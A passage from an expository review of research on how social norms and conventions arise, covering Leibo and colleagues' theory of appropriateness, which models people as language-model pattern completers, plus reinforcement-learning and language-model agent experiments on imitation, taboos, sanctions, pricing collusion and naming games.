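2. The actor searches its memory, M, for entries that resemble the contents of the workspace, and adds them.
3. The actor may put questions to its pattern-completion network, p, such as how long it is until the next meal. The answers also go into the workspace.
4. The actor asks the network what it does next, and the answer becomes its action, a.
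5. The actor stores the whole episode in memory.

The network p is a language model, which gives every possible continuation of a text a probability. In symbols, the action is

a ~ p(· | φ(z))

Here φ is the wording that turns the workspace into a question, and ~ means the actor draws an answer at random according to the network's probabilities.

In the main example, Alice sees an apple and a banana on a table. She knows from memory that she is hungry and likes apples. Suppose the network then gives an 80 per cent probability that she eats the apple and a 20 per cent probability that she eats the banana. If she also remembers that her friend Bob asked her to save the apple for him, the two probabilities might be reversed. A memory that apples are forbidden would probably have a stronger effect, and she would recall it in many other situations, whereas Bob's request matters only in this one.

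If a plate were on the table instead of the banana, Alice would not need to remember that plates are inedible, because the network learned this from its training text. If she first asked herself when her next meal was, and the answer was a feast in an hour, she might eat nothing.

Bob's request changes what Alice does only because it is part of the text that the network has to continue. No number in this model represents how much she enjoys apples or cares about Bob. Leibo and colleagues compare her to an actor who plays Alice by working out what Alice would do and then doing it.

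### Two ways to decide

An actor can ask itself several questions in a row, so the same model can represent different ways of making a decision. Leibo and colleagues contrast two of these ways. The questions on the right come from the political scientists James March and Johan Olsen.

| Expected value | Appropriateness |
|---|---|
| What are my options? | What kind of situation is this? |
| What would follow from each? | What kind of person am I? |
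| Which option has the highest expected value? | What does a person such as I do in a situation such as this? |

In the traffic-light experiment, where waiting only lost people money, someone who asked the questions on the left would have run the light. Someone who asked those on the right might have answered that this was a red light, that she was a law-abiding person, and that law-abiding people wait. Leibo and colleagues claim only that people behave as if they asked themselves such questions.

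At Leibo's (2025) lecture *A Theory of Appropriateness with Applications to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a listener suggested that it may make little difference whether Alice asks what she should do or what a person like her should do. Leibo answered that a language model represents what anybody in a given role should do, so people can learn about roles they don't have. For example, a newly elected president already knows a good deal about how presidents should behave, although nobody has ever rewarded or punished her for how she did the job.

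### Editing memories

The philosopher Ruth Millikan defined conventions as patterns that people reproduce because of the weight of precedent, and Leibo and colleagues turned her definition into a test. Suppose a woman answers the phone with "hello", and we replace "hello" with "duck duck duck" in her memories of phone calls, whoever said it. If she is sensitive to convention, she becomes more likely to say "duck duck duck" herself as the share of changed memories rises, and once all of them have changed, she is more likely to say it than "hello". Nobody can edit a person's memories this way, but it is easy to do with a language model agent whose memories are lines of text.

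The researcher must also replace words similar in meaning to "hello", such as "hi". In the theory, two phrases have similar meanings if swapping them barely alters the network's predictions. The researcher measures the change by adding up P ln(P/Q) over all possible continuations, where P is a continuation's probability before the swap and Q is its probability afterwards. Suppose that after "hello" callers give their name 70 per cent of the time and ask a question 30 per cent of the time. The sum is about 0.001 if "hi" changes these figures to 68 and 32, and about 1 if "duck duck duck" changes them to 10 and 90.

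Some conventions work only if many people all follow them, so one tourist who doesn't know the local habits can hold up everybody else. If each of 20 passengers on a crowded platform follows the convention 99 per cent of the time, all 20 follow it together about 82 per cent of the time. If each follows it only 95 per cent of the time, the figure falls to 36 per cent.

### Disapproval as information

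In most game theory, a sanction lowers the payoff of the person who receives it. Leibo and colleagues instead define a sanction as information from other people that changes which actions are likely. Suppose a friend tells you that the prime minister behaved disgracefully. The prime minister never hears the remark and loses nothing, but you have learned something about how prime ministers should behave, which may affect whom you criticise and how you vote.

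This definition helps explain how people learn norms from gossip without being punished themselves. Words such as "encourage" and "discourage" may still suggest rewards. Leibo and colleagues accept that sanctions could be translated into rewards, but they think this would complicate a simple explanation.

Leibo and colleagues call a behaviour a norm if a widely shared convention of sanctioning encourages it or discourages its alternative. Queueing is a norm because strangers across a whole society frown at people who push in, and they do so because others have done so before. One of the researchers grew up in a family that encouraged everyone to wash their hands on coming home. They don't call this convention a norm because it applied only within the family. They reserve the word for behaviour among strangers, since what is appropriate between friends depends on their history together.

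A norm can govern behaviour that is not itself conventional, as long as the disapproval of breaking it is. Carpenters, for example, admire a sturdy joint and criticise a weak one, although a sturdy joint would be useful whatever anyone thought of it. Leibo and colleagues also describe a study of the Turkana, herders in north-west Kenya who organise cattle raids. People there were more willing to punish a hypothetical warrior who let the others down through cowardice than one who did so through lack of skill, so they were evidently responding to the breach of a norm and not just to poor performance.

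### Would such norms last?

Leibo and colleagues conjecture that populations with established norms will tend to keep them. Whenever someone frowns at a queue-jumper, those who see it become more likely to queue and to frown at the next person who pushes in. A second conjecture is that newcomers will adopt the norms they find, because they see the same frowns.

This gives a simple explanation of why people punish others even when doing so leaves them worse off, which is that they have seen it done. However, the definitions don't imply that punishment will last. Suppose that 70 per cent of people's memories of queue-jumping include a frown. If they frown at the next queue-jumper with a probability of 70 per cent, the share of frowns will drift up and down by chance, like the popularity of first names that parents copy at random. For frowning to recover after a chance decline, people would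 have to copy the majority response more often than its share of their memories, as conformists do. The definition of sensitivity to convention allows either kind of copying.

Henrich and Boyd also relied on people copying the majority, but they could calculate how much conformity was needed to make up for what punishers lose. The theory of appropriateness has no payoffs, so finding such a figure would require measuring how a particular network responds.

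Newcomers will adopt local norms only if they recognise which actions are sanctions. The anthropologist Jean Briggs, who lived with Inuit people in northern Canada, repeatedly failed to understand her hosts' warnings against showing emotion in public, and they had to use stronger and stronger sanctions before she did. The conjecture therefore assumes that newcomers' pattern-completion networks are similar enough to everyone else's to recognise the same sanctions. Experiments with language models have since tested how newcomers behave.

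### Rules in memory and norms in the weights

Leibo and colleagues call norms explicit when people can state them exactly, as with a speed limit or the rules of a card game. Other norms are implicit, meaning that people agree on what breaks them but can't put the standard into words. For example, people learn how far apart to sit when they talk, but few could name the distance. In one study, Japanese people sat further apart than Venezuelans, with Americans in between.

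In the model, an explicit norm is a sentence in memory that affects behaviour only when the actor retrieves it. An implicit norm is part of the network's weights and works without retrieval. An explicit norm can become implicit through repetition. A new card player has to keep recalling the rules, but after enough evenings she no longer thinks of illegal moves. Leibo and colleagues model this by training the network further on what the actor has retrieved and done. If a researcher deleted the rule from the actor's memory after this training, the actor would still follow it, whereas deleting it on the first evening would have left the actor unable to play.

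Explicit and implicit norms can conflict. On a road with a limit of 65 miles an hour, everyone may drive at 75. Leibo and colleagues think that people usually follow implicit norms when nobody is watching, but may follow a law in public if the police enforce it. If drivers keep to the limit often enough, they may come to do so even on an empty road.

Implicit norms are also hard to change by argument. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues asked people about harmless but offensive acts done in private, such as cleaning a toilet with the national flag or eating a pet dog that had already died. Many insisted that the acts were wrong even after they ran out of reasons. According to the theory, the judgement comes from the weights, and people generate the reasons separately, as text, when someone asks for them.

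The theory treats careful thought as a longer chain of completions. Suppose a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people quickly answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but working through the sum gives 5 cents. A second task, such as remembering a list of digits, takes up space in the workspace and breaks the chain, so it should disrupt explicit norms more than implicit ones. In an experiment that Leibo and colleagues cite, a distracting task stopped people from rationalising their moral judgements but did not change the judgements.

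Longer chains of thought don't always lead to better answers. Dan Kahan and his colleagues gave people a misleading table of figures about a gun ban and crime. Those who were good with numbers were sometimes better at finding reasons to reject a result that went against their politics. Theories in which careful thought corrects careless intuition have trouble explaining this. In the theory of appropriateness, a person's political identity can influence every step of their reasoning, and being good with numbers helps them make better excuses.

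### How close is the comparison with the brain?

Leibo and colleagues match each part of the model to a part of the brain. Memory corresponds to the hippocampus, which stores recent episodes, and the pattern-completion network corresponds to the neocortex, which learns more slowly. During sleep, the hippocampus replays recent activity, including activity from learning a new rule. This may help transfer the rule to the neocortex, much as further training moves information from a language model's context into its weights.

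Patients with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, an area at the front of the brain, provide some support. Several made sexual remarks to research staff, and one lifted a staff member off her feet to hug and kiss her. According to Leibo and colleagues, such patients can still behave properly if they make an effort, as one would expect if they had lost implicit norms but kept explicit ones. Researchers have also found that language models can predict much of the activity in the brain's language areas, and that models that are better at predicting the next word also predict this activity better. But those experiments measured how people understand language, and don't show that people choose their actions in the same way.

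Dopamine is a strong point in favor of theories based on reward. This chemical messenger in the brain behaves much like the learning signal in a reinforcement learning program, and Leibo and colleagues admit that their theory doesn't immediately suggest a role for it. They reply that their model suggests other links, such as one between a faulty chain of completions and poor planning.

The team offers a model whose predictions people can check against data. In the lecture, Leibo said that the team does not claim the brain really works like a language model. The theory could therefore hold even if the comparison with the brain failed, but for the same reason, findings about the hippocampus and the language areas are only weak evidence for it.

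### Doing without payoffs

Rational-choice theory explains behaviour by assuming that people choose the option with the highest expected utility, where utility is a number that measures how much they value an outcome. The modeller has to supply these numbers, and changing them can alter the result, as it did in Axelrod's norms game. Leibo and colleagues object that no one knows the right numbers for most real situations.

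Incentives can still matter under the theory of appropriateness. In one thought experiment, an actor's workspace includes the sentence "The goal of game G is to maximize r" and a description of the current state of play. When asked what the actor does next, a powerful enough network will output the move that maximises r. Pattern completion can therefore reproduce whatever a theory of maximisation predicts. In this account, a goal is a piece of text that affects what comes next, and it can disappear when the situation changes.

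In his lecture, Leibo described the two approaches as deeply equivalent and argued for the theory of appropriateness because it is simpler. He and his colleagues argue that both approaches need something like a language model to represent common sense, but only rational-choice theory also needs a reward function. They compare reward functions to epicycles, the extra circles that ancient astronomers added to the planets' orbits to make their theory fit.

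This argument is most convincing against a reinforcement learning agent that already has a language model's knowledge of the world, and less so against a model like Young's. His example of two competing kinds of money needs only a few payoffs, and anyone can calculate from them which kind will prevail. A language model contains billions of numbers that nobody can interpret one by one. The theory of appropriateness makes fewer kinds of assumption, but the model that makes its predictions is far more complicated.

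### Where tastes come from

Rational-choice models usually take people's tastes as given, but in the theory of appropriateness, tastes develop within the model. Suppose a woman grows up among people who play Mongolian folk music. When she asks herself what kind of person she is, she recalls many happy hours listening to it and few listening to dance music. She concludes that she is someone who prefers folk music, so she chooses it again, which gives her more such memories. The philosopher J. L. Mackie made a similar claim about morality, that people approve of monogamy because they live in a monogamous society, not the other way round.

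The same process can make people's views more extreme. Suppose half the people around you rank three options in the order A, B, C, and the other half rank them C, B, A. Everyone would accept B. But people usually mention only their favourite, so you hear mostly about A and C, and you learn that people choose one extreme or the other. The model produces this result without a special assumption about polarisation, although Leibo and colleagues note that many other mechanisms could produce it.

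Defenders of rational choice can extend the theory so that people form tastes slowly and act on them quickly. Leibo and colleagues consider this another complication added to save the theory. But researchers modeled changing preferences long before language models existed, as Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman did for family size in Italy. A language model can represent a much wider range of tastes, and the reasons people give for them, but it isn't needed to explain how a taste spreads.

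### Is rationality a norm?

If calculating expected value is just one series of questions that people can learn to ask, being rational can itself be a norm. Leibo and colleagues point out that an economics journal will reject a paper that violates the accepted theory of choice, and that a manager who makes a big decision without a cost-benefit analysis may face criticism. Elsewhere, people may expect a decision to be justified by a good story or an elder's advice. This would explain why academic disciplines have different standards of argument.

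The best example is a study of bow makers among the Hadza of Tanzania. Their bows work well and provide most of the meat they eat. Yet expert makers did not understand some of the trade-offs in the design, and most participants justified their choices with remarks such as "it is the Hadza way". They seem to have been asking what a good bow maker does rather than which design would perform best.

An economist could reply that people may behave as if they were maximising, whatever they are thinking. The Hadza, for example, may have arrived at a good bow design because hunters copied bows that shot well. The bow's success would then help to explain why the norm exists, even if no bow maker calculates anything. Leibo and colleagues accept that norms of reasoning can spread because they help people predict events or achieve their goals. The theory therefore removes payoffs from the individual's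 decision, but it may still need something like them to explain which norms survive.

### Have the preferences really gone?

A trained network may contain the preferences the theory is meant to do without. Leibo and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the network "induces a latent preference ordering" over possible actions. They also assumed its choices reflect fairly sensible and stable preferences.

Any set of probabilities can be rewritten as utilities. Economists often assume that people choose an option with probability proportional to e^u, where u is its utility. If Alice chooses the apple 80 per cent of the time and the banana 20 per cent, the apple's utility is higher by ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. After Bob's request, the banana's utility is higher by the same amount. An observer who saw only Alice's choices could not tell whether she was completing a pattern or weighing utilities that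 depend on the situation.

Leibo and colleagues would answer that such utilities merely summarise what the network does in one situation, and that no single scale covers every situation. They imagine someone planning a holiday. Her wish to rest makes her prefer the beach to the mountains, her love of adventure the mountains to a cultural trip, and her curiosity the cultural trip to the beach. No fixed utilities could produce these circular preferences, because the beach would need a higher utility than itself. A network can produce them easily because each pair of options evokes a different motive.

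The theory does not need one fixed set of preferences, but it moves many preferences into the language model's weights rather than eliminating them. Although a researcher can build a simulation on a language model without writing a reward function, the model's behaviour usually still depends partly on the rewards its developers used in training.

### Starting with culture

Leibo and colleagues call their theory "society-first" because it starts with adults who already know a culture. They acknowledge that it explains less about how culture began, or how children develop before they acquire one. But it can represent the social lives of competent adults in far more detail than a model of strangers who know nothing.

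This choice is reasonable for many purposes, but it limits what the theory can explain. Agents in the naming game start with no words and end up sharing one, whereas a language model has already been trained on text about queues, tips and funerals. If a group of language model agents begins to queue, they may have worked out a new norm together, or each may have reproduced an old one. A theory of how norms originate has to explain the first precedents as well as how people reproduce them.

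### What could prove it wrong?

A flexible enough predictor can fit almost any result after the event. The theory can explain why a participant waited at the traffic light by supposing she saw it as a red light, or why she jumped it by supposing she saw it as a game for money. If some people follow a rule whatever others do, implicit norms in the weights can explain it, and if others change their behaviour, new information in the workspace can. Even a failure to maximise r can be explained by a network that was too weak or a chain of reasoning that went wrong.

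To make the theory testable, researchers have to choose the network, the memories and the questions before they see the result. They can do this with language model agents, for instance by changing half of an agent's memories and measuring how often its greeting changes. With people, they can only vary what participants see. The theory would predict the effect of a single rule-breaker in the forked-path experiment, but so would Bicchieri's and any other theory in which people pay attention to what others do. Predicting how much compliance would fall would be a stricter test.

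*A Guide to the Theory of Appropriateness Papers* lists five papers, all with Leibo as an author. One applies the theory to shopping.

### Handbags on a first date

Demand for some luxury goods rises as they become more expensive, which economists call a Veblen effect. The usual explanation is that an expensive watch shows that its owner is rich, because a poor person could not afford it. However, this doesn't explain why people settle on one expensive object and not another, or why signals that cost little or nothing, such as slang or a team's colours, also work. *A Generative Model of Conspicuous Consumption and Status Signaling* (Cross, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2026) suggests that goods acquire status when people see others with them, hear others admire them, and come to regard them as what people like themselves own.

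The test used 50 language model agents with different life stories, all living in Los Angeles. Some had around $500, and others had more than $100,000. On each of five days, the agents took part in five rounds of buying and selling food, clothes, gadgets and accessories. Then they went on a first date. Each agent read a description of one thing its partner was wearing, such as a Rolex watch, and the two talked for 80 turns. The agents remembered these conversations when they next went shopping. Agents in a control group only shopped.

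Status goods made up about 35 per cent of purchases among agents who went on dates, and 21 per cent among those who didn't. The difference in bids was larger, at 31 per cent against about 12 per cent. Another control group, whose agents had daily experiences such as going to work but no dates, behaved much like the one that only shopped. Prices of Chanel handbags and Labubu dolls rose sharply after the first dates, but barely moved in the control group. Labubu dolls weren't well known when the developers collected the model's training data.

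Rising prices could have made the goods more attractive, so Cross and colleagues repeated the experiment with fixed prices. The agents bought even more status goods. In another version, the researchers replaced real brands with invented ones, such as the Serrurier Juliette handbag, and found the same effect. The agents could not have been repeating what they had read about these invented brands. They may still have recognised the type, since an elegant French name on a handbag suggests luxury to anyone familiar with advertising. Cross and colleagues accept this, and describe the invented names as fitting into an idea of status that the model had already learned.

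Cross and colleagues found similar effects where nothing was for sale. Agents could share a political video that expressed outrage or a harmless one about cake decorating, and they could give to charity publicly or anonymously. They chose the more visible signals more often when they had a social life. The researchers also found that influential agents could create separate subcultures by approving of some things and disapproving of others.

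These results show that pattern completion can produce fashions without a modeller specifying anyone's taste for handbags. They are weaker evidence against incentives, because the dates both showed agents what others were wearing and gave them someone to impress. Shoppers who calculated expected value would also spend more on clothes if they had a date every evening, and less if nobody would ever see the clothes. A version in which agents saw other people's clothes, but nobody saw theirs, would show how much of the effect comes from precedent alone.

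## Can reinforcement learning agents learn to copy, comply and enforce?

A reinforcement learning agent can start with random weights and, unlike a language model, no exposure to human culture. If a group of such agents begins to copy, follow rules or punish, the behaviour must come from their training or from something their designers built in. Researchers ran most of the main experiments between 2018 and 2024.

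### Following a guide

Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*, trained agents in simulated worlds with hills, obstacles and several coloured spheres. An agent earned a point for each sphere it entered in the right order and lost a point for each mistake. The order repeated in a cycle and differed from world to world, and the agent started with no information about it. Five spheres can form 24 cycles, and two were right (one was the reverse of the other), so a guess succeeded one time in twelve. A scripted guide that followed the right order also moved through the world. The agent earned nothing for staying near the guide, so copying helped only because the guide's route led to points.

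To measure how much an agent learned from the guide, the researchers compared its score in three situations. Write F for its score when the guide was present throughout, H when the guide left halfway, S when there was no guide, and E for the guide's own score. The measure is

½(F − S)/E + ½(H − S)/E

Suppose the guide scores 20. An agent that follows it perfectly but forgets the route at once scores 20, 10 and 0 in the three situations, which gives 0.75. One that also remembers the route scores 20, 20 and 0, which gives 1. An agent that ignores the guide gets 0 on this measure, however high its scores are.

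Agents needed memory, a guide, and extra training in predicting where the guide was. If any one of these was missing, they failed to solve even part of the task. If the guide never disappeared during training, agents learned to follow it sooner but couldn't continue the task without it. In worlds with obstacles, agents hardly learned at all unless the training worlds varied, and they did best when the worlds became harder as their skill improved.

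In a small, flat world that never got harder, agents first explored, then followed the guide, then remembered its route, and finally learned to find the right order without it by testing different ones. Agents that had not first learned from a guide never developed this last ability. Copying therefore helped agents learn individually, rather than simply competing with individual learning as it does in Rogers's model. When the worlds kept getting larger, agents continued to rely on the guide.

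The agents could also learn from a person. A member of the team recorded routes through worlds that the agents had never seen, and the researchers replayed the recordings in place of the scripted guide. With four spheres and no obstacles, the agents reached 0.85 on the measure, although the person moved quite differently from the guide. Only one person recorded routes, so it isn't certain that the agents could follow people in general.

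The agent copied its guides very faithfully. In 1,000 trials with scripted guides, it always went round the cycle in the direction it had seen, although the other direction would have earned the same reward. It also copied a guide that took a wrong route, and kept to that route after the guide had gone. Bhoopchand and colleagues were not surprised, since the guides in training had nearly always been right. They suggest that training with unreliable guides might teach agents to choose whom to copy.

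The team took up Heyes's idea that people learn how to copy. Their results show that an agent can learn to copy through rewards for its own success, but they also trained it to predict the guide's position, which built in some attention to others. They do not present their method as a model of how children develop.

### What harmless rules reveal

The guide did not mind whether the agent followed it, so the route was not a norm. Where norms do exist, people need to know whether others will enforce them. Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018), in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, argued that silly rules can help people find this out. (*NormGym* (2026) and *Reading the Room* (2026) use such rules to test language models.)

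Their example is the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil. Awá men spend at least four hours a day making and repairing arrows. They use only dark feathers and keep the arrows warm in smoke. On nine hunting trips they carried 402 arrows but used only nine, and they shot most of their game with a shotgun. But these customs matter to them. Others mock the one man who uses brightly coloured feathers and makes unusually long arrows, and he does not socialise with the rest of the village.

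In the model, members of a group meet in pairs, one as a potential victim and the other as a bystander, while an outsider considers breaking a rule. The outsider complies if the bystander is a punisher. If the rule is important, the victim gains 1 when the outsider complies and loses 1 otherwise. If the rule is silly, the victim gets 0 either way. Members can leave the group at any time and get 0, so staying is worthwhile only if more than half of the others punish.

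Suppose a member thinks that 60 per cent of the others punish, but bases this estimate on the equivalent of only two encounters. If the next bystander does nothing, her estimate drops to 1.2/3, or 40 per cent. If she had based it on 50 encounters, it would drop only to 59 per cent. At 40 per cent, she can expect to lose 0.2 as the victim in an important encounter, so she may leave even though the bystander was an exception. But if nine encounters in ten involve silly rules, she can watch several more bystanders before deciding, at very little risk.

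Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated 1,000 groups of 100 members for each combination of settings. In one set, 60 per cent of members punished, but everyone had become unsure how many did. When nine in ten encounters involved silly rules, about three-quarters of the groups still existed after roughly 250 important encounters per member, with an average of 50 members left. Groups with fewer silly rules lost most of their members. When only 40 per cent punished, so that members were better off leaving, the groups with many silly rules broke up much sooner.

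This works only if enforcing silly rules takes little payoff. Punishers in the model give up a little of their payoff in every encounter to signal that they will punish. If each signal reduces a punisher's payoff by 0.02, and there are nine silly encounters for every important one, ten signals reduce it by 0.2. When 60 per cent punish, an important encounter is worth only 0.1 to a member on average, because she gains 0.2 as the victim and nothing as the bystander. If everyone already knows how many others punish, silly rules bring no benefit to offset this loss. The argument therefore suits a rule about the colour of feathers better than a custom of carrying hundreds of arrows that nobody uses.

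The model also assumes that people who punish breaches of silly rules will punish breaches of important ones. If many people mocked bright feathers but ignored theft, the mockery would be little help in judging whether belongings were safe unattended. Axelrod's norms game had a similar weakness because it used one trait for two kinds of punishment.

### Poisonous berries

Agents in that model start out with the rules and the ability to punish. In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020) instead studied agents that had to learn how to enforce rules and why they should comply. Eight agents at a time, from a population of 12, gathered berries of 24 colours on a grid. Each berry gave 4 points. One colour was poisonous, but the poison took effect only after 100 steps, when it reduced the value of all further berries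 to 1. By then the agent had eaten many other berries, so it was hard to learn which one had caused the harm.

Agents could also punish one another by firing a beam, which took 35 points from the target and 20 from the agent that fired. The researchers compared three conditions:

- In the first, there was no taboo.
- In the second, an agent that ate the poisonous berry changed colour in the eyes of the others. Any agent that then hit it received 35 points, for a net gain of 15.
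- In the third, eating one particular harmless berry had the same consequences as eating the poisonous one.

Without a taboo, agents never learned to avoid the poison. With one, they first stopped firing at innocent agents, then became good at hitting offenders, and only then began to avoid the forbidden berry. They could learn to avoid it without discovering that it was poisonous, because punishment came much sooner than the poison took effect. People can also benefit from a norm without knowing why it works. Some groups in Latin America add ash to maize when they cook it, which helps prevent the disease pellagra, but they generally explain the practice only as a tradition.

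Adding the silly taboo made agents better at avoiding the poison. Later in training, they also ate fewer forbidden berries in total than agents with one taboo, although they had twice as many kinds to avoid. However, their total score was higher only in the middle of training. When Köster and colleagues divided training into ten periods, the difference was clearest in the third and fourth. Enforcement still lowered the group's total score, by 20 points for every hit on an offender and 55 for every hit on an innocent agent.

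In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Koster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) attribute the benefit to practice. Offenders look the same whichever forbidden berry they have eaten, so a second taboo gives agents more opportunities to learn how to find and hit them. Agents also use this skill to enforce the important taboo. The practice seems to have made their aim more reliable too. Some groups with one taboo went back to firing at innocent agents after learning not to, but none with two taboos did. The benefit tended to be larger when the poison took longer to work or there were more kinds of berry, though not in every case.

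The berry experiment does not explain where taboos come from, because the program supplied them. It also avoided the problem of second-order free riding by making punishment profitable, whereas students in Fehr and Gächter's experiment lost money whenever they punished someone. The berry experiment therefore shows how a silly rule can help agents learn to punish, but not why they would punish at a loss.

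### Punishing with the group

In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021), the agents' own behaviour determined what was forbidden. Each agent had information about every sanction in the group. A classifier in its network used this information to predict whether the others would punish a given behaviour. The agent received a bonus for punishing if the predicted probability was at least 50 per cent, and a penalty for punishing if it was lower.

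This rule strengthens patterns that arise by chance. Suppose agents happen to have punished some behaviour on 60 per cent of occasions. If the classifiers have learned this, every agent gets a bonus each time it punishes that behaviour, so punishment becomes even more common. In effect, the agents apply conformist transmission to punishment. In the theory of appropriateness, a pattern of frowning can recover after a chance decline only if something similar happens.

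In one of the two test games, agents could replant berry patches in red, green or blue, and each colour grew faster the more of the field it covered. Half the agents got twice as much from red berries as from the others, and half got twice as much from green. Agents therefore had to agree on a colour, and they also had to do some planting, although each did better by eating while others planted. An agent took on the colour it had last planted and could turn grey after eating, which helped others recognise free riders. In the second game, apples grew only if agents concentrated on cleaning up one of two kinds of pollution.

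Agents with the classifier and the bonus coordinated better and earned more than ordinary agents in both games, even after subtracting the harm done by punishment. They punished at least as often, so the improvement must have come from how they used punishment.

Not all groups settled on a good norm. If agents happened to plant a lot of blue berries early on and punished free riders, they could end up enforcing blue, which nobody preferred. As a simplified example, suppose each colour's growth rate is proportional to its share of the field, and a berry is worth 2 to agents that prefer its colour and 1 to the rest. If a field of one colour produces one berry per agent, an all-red or all-green field is worth 1.5 per agent on average, and an all-blue field is worth 1. An even mixture produces only a third as many berries, worth about 0.44 per agent if they eat whatever they find. A group that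 settles on blue therefore does much better than one that settles on nothing, but gets a third less than it would with red or green.

The norms also depended on how the classifier learned. Vinitsky and colleagues had to stop its training after a certain point. When they let it continue in the pollution game, scores rose quickly and then fell, possibly because agents stopped doing what the group punished and the classifier, without new examples, lost what it had learned. Agents that learned only from sanctions they had seen themselves did better than ordinary agents, but not as well as those with information about all sanctions. In a village, gossip could spread this information. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026), language model agents can instead enforce norms by reporting one another, and an offender may lose all further rewards.

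The designers built in the bonus for punishing with the group. The experiment therefore shows what such a motive can do, but not how it could arise and survive among people who lose by acting on it, which theories of punishment also have to explain.

### Inferring rules without sanctions

Agents that learn norms from sanctions by trial and error need millions of steps. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024) describes agents that could learn most of a group's rules in 300 steps without sanctions. These agents started with a list of 68 possible rules and a model of how others would behave under each. They assumed that everyone else knew the rules and mostly followed them, and they revised their beliefs using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability from evidence.

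Suppose an agent thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that a rule forbids picking apples on other agents' land. It expects others to pass up such apples 90 per cent of the time if the rule exists, and 30 per cent of the time if it does not. Each time it sees someone pass up such an apple, the odds that the rule exists triple. They start at 1 to 19, so after six observations they are 729 to 19, a probability of about 97 per cent. If the agent then sees someone take one, the odds fall to a seventh of that, and the probability drops to about 85 per cent.

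In the main experiment, a newcomer watched three experienced agents that followed up to five rules, such as cleaning the river when it was polluted. With all five in force, the newcomer identified 83 per cent of them on average after 300 steps, but only about a third of the rules it believed in were real. For example, newcomers inferred that agents must not move when more than 55 per cent of the river was dirty. The river never got that dirty because the others kept cleaning it. Children who disapprove of an unusual taste in music also seem to mistake what is common for what is required. Seeing what others punished could help a learner distinguish rules from common behaviour.

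Newcomers also missed rules that were difficult to follow. One rule required farmers to pay the agents that cleaned the river, which meant running after them with apples. Farmers often failed to pay, so newcomers tended to conclude that there was no such rule.

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan then replaced older agents with new ones that had to learn the rules by observation. A rule against eating too many apples persisted even when agents lived for only 50 steps, but agents did not reliably pass on obligations such as cleaning the river, even when they lived for 600 steps. Only agents in the same role could demonstrate an obligation, and agents unsure of the rules kept changing which ones they followed, sometimes halfway through a task.

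Groups of three agents with no established rules also came to believe in the same rules, many of them silly. The designers had given the agents a motive to follow any rule they believed in, whether or not it was useful. Under a definition based on sanctions, these rules are not norms. They come closer to being norms on Bicchieri's account, although the agents formed expectations only about what others would do, not about what others approved of. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan point out that designers can often give machines a motive to comply, but sanctions matter when designers cannot control other agents' motives.

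### Price wars

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) found that pricing programs rewarded only for their own profit learned to punish price cuts with price wars, after which prices gradually rose again. The programs did not communicate and had no built-in reward for following one another's rules.

Suppose two sellers each earn 10 a week at the high price. A seller that undercuts the other earns 15 that week, but in a price war each earns only 6 a week. If the war lasts two weeks, the seller that started it earns 27 over three weeks instead of 30, so the price cut isn't worthwhile. If the war lasted only one week, that seller would earn 21 over two weeks instead of 20, so the threat of a war wouldn't deter it. The other seller also loses money during the war, but it gets the high price back afterwards.

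Calvano and colleagues found the same behaviour when they changed the number of sellers, gave them different costs or demand, or added uncertainty. Anagnou and Salge compare the pricing programs with financial firms that compete to trade fastest. A new cable between Chicago and New York cut a signal's round-trip time from 16 to 13 milliseconds, and microwave links soon cut it to 8.5. All the firms had to keep getting faster because none could punish another for being fast. The pricing programs, by contrast, could punish one another, which helps explain why their prices differed from run to run.

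Price wars solve a prisoner's dilemma for the sellers, but their customers pay more as a result. Enforcement can therefore help everyone who takes part in it while harming people outside the group. The total scores in the berry games would not reflect such harm, because they included only the agents that gathered berries and punished one another.

### Farmers and free riders

In *Emergence of Agriculture in an Artificial Society of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Hamon, Sánchez-Fibla and colleagues (2026) studied how a useful practice could survive in a group where agents could not punish free riders. The agents lived on a grid with three kinds of plant: a valuable crop, a weed that crowded out the crop, and a wild plant that gave a little food without work. They could carry seeds and water, harvest plants, and clear weeds.

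Groups of four agents learned to farm without instruction, clearing weeds in summer and spreading water and seeds in winter. They did so only when wild food was scarce and they gave enough weight to future rewards. In successful runs, an agent valued a reward one step away at 99.9 per cent of an immediate one, so a reward a year, or 40 steps, away was still worth 96 per cent. At 90 per cent per step, it would be worth only about 1.5 per cent, and agents would have little reason to plant anything. Agents that had learned to farm continued even when wild food became plentiful again.

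In groups of more than about five, farming did not take hold because too many agents ate crops that others had tended. The researchers then let the population change, so that an agent with a high enough score produced a copy of itself with the same strategy and one with a very low score died. Farming now spread as the population grew towards a limit of 32, and the amount of crop kept increasing after the population reached that limit.

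Hamon and colleagues call this social learning but acknowledge that it is a minimal version. The newcomers received a complete strategy from a parent, much as animals inherit genes, rather than learning by watching farmers. It is not obvious why copying protected farming, since free riders with high scores could also produce copies. In the prisoner's dilemma, copying successful people makes cooperation disappear. One likely reason is that a farmer's copy could farm from the start. Agents in a large group of fixed size, by contrast, all had to learn at the same time, and many may have found it easier to eat other agents' crops before anyone had learned to farm well.

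## Do populations of language models form conventions, and are these norms?

Language models are trained on so much text about human behaviour that when a group of them agrees on something, it is hard to tell whether the group formed a new convention or repeated one from their training data.

### Ten letters and 24 agents

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had groups of 24 language model agents play a version of the naming game, which people had earlier played by choosing names for a face. A program repeatedly paired two agents at random, and each chose one of ten letters. If the letters matched, both agents gained 100 points; otherwise both lost 50. Before choosing, each agent read the rules, an instruction to maximise its own points, and a record of its last five rounds, but nothing that mentioned a group.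 The program shuffled the list of letters every time so that no letter benefited from its position.

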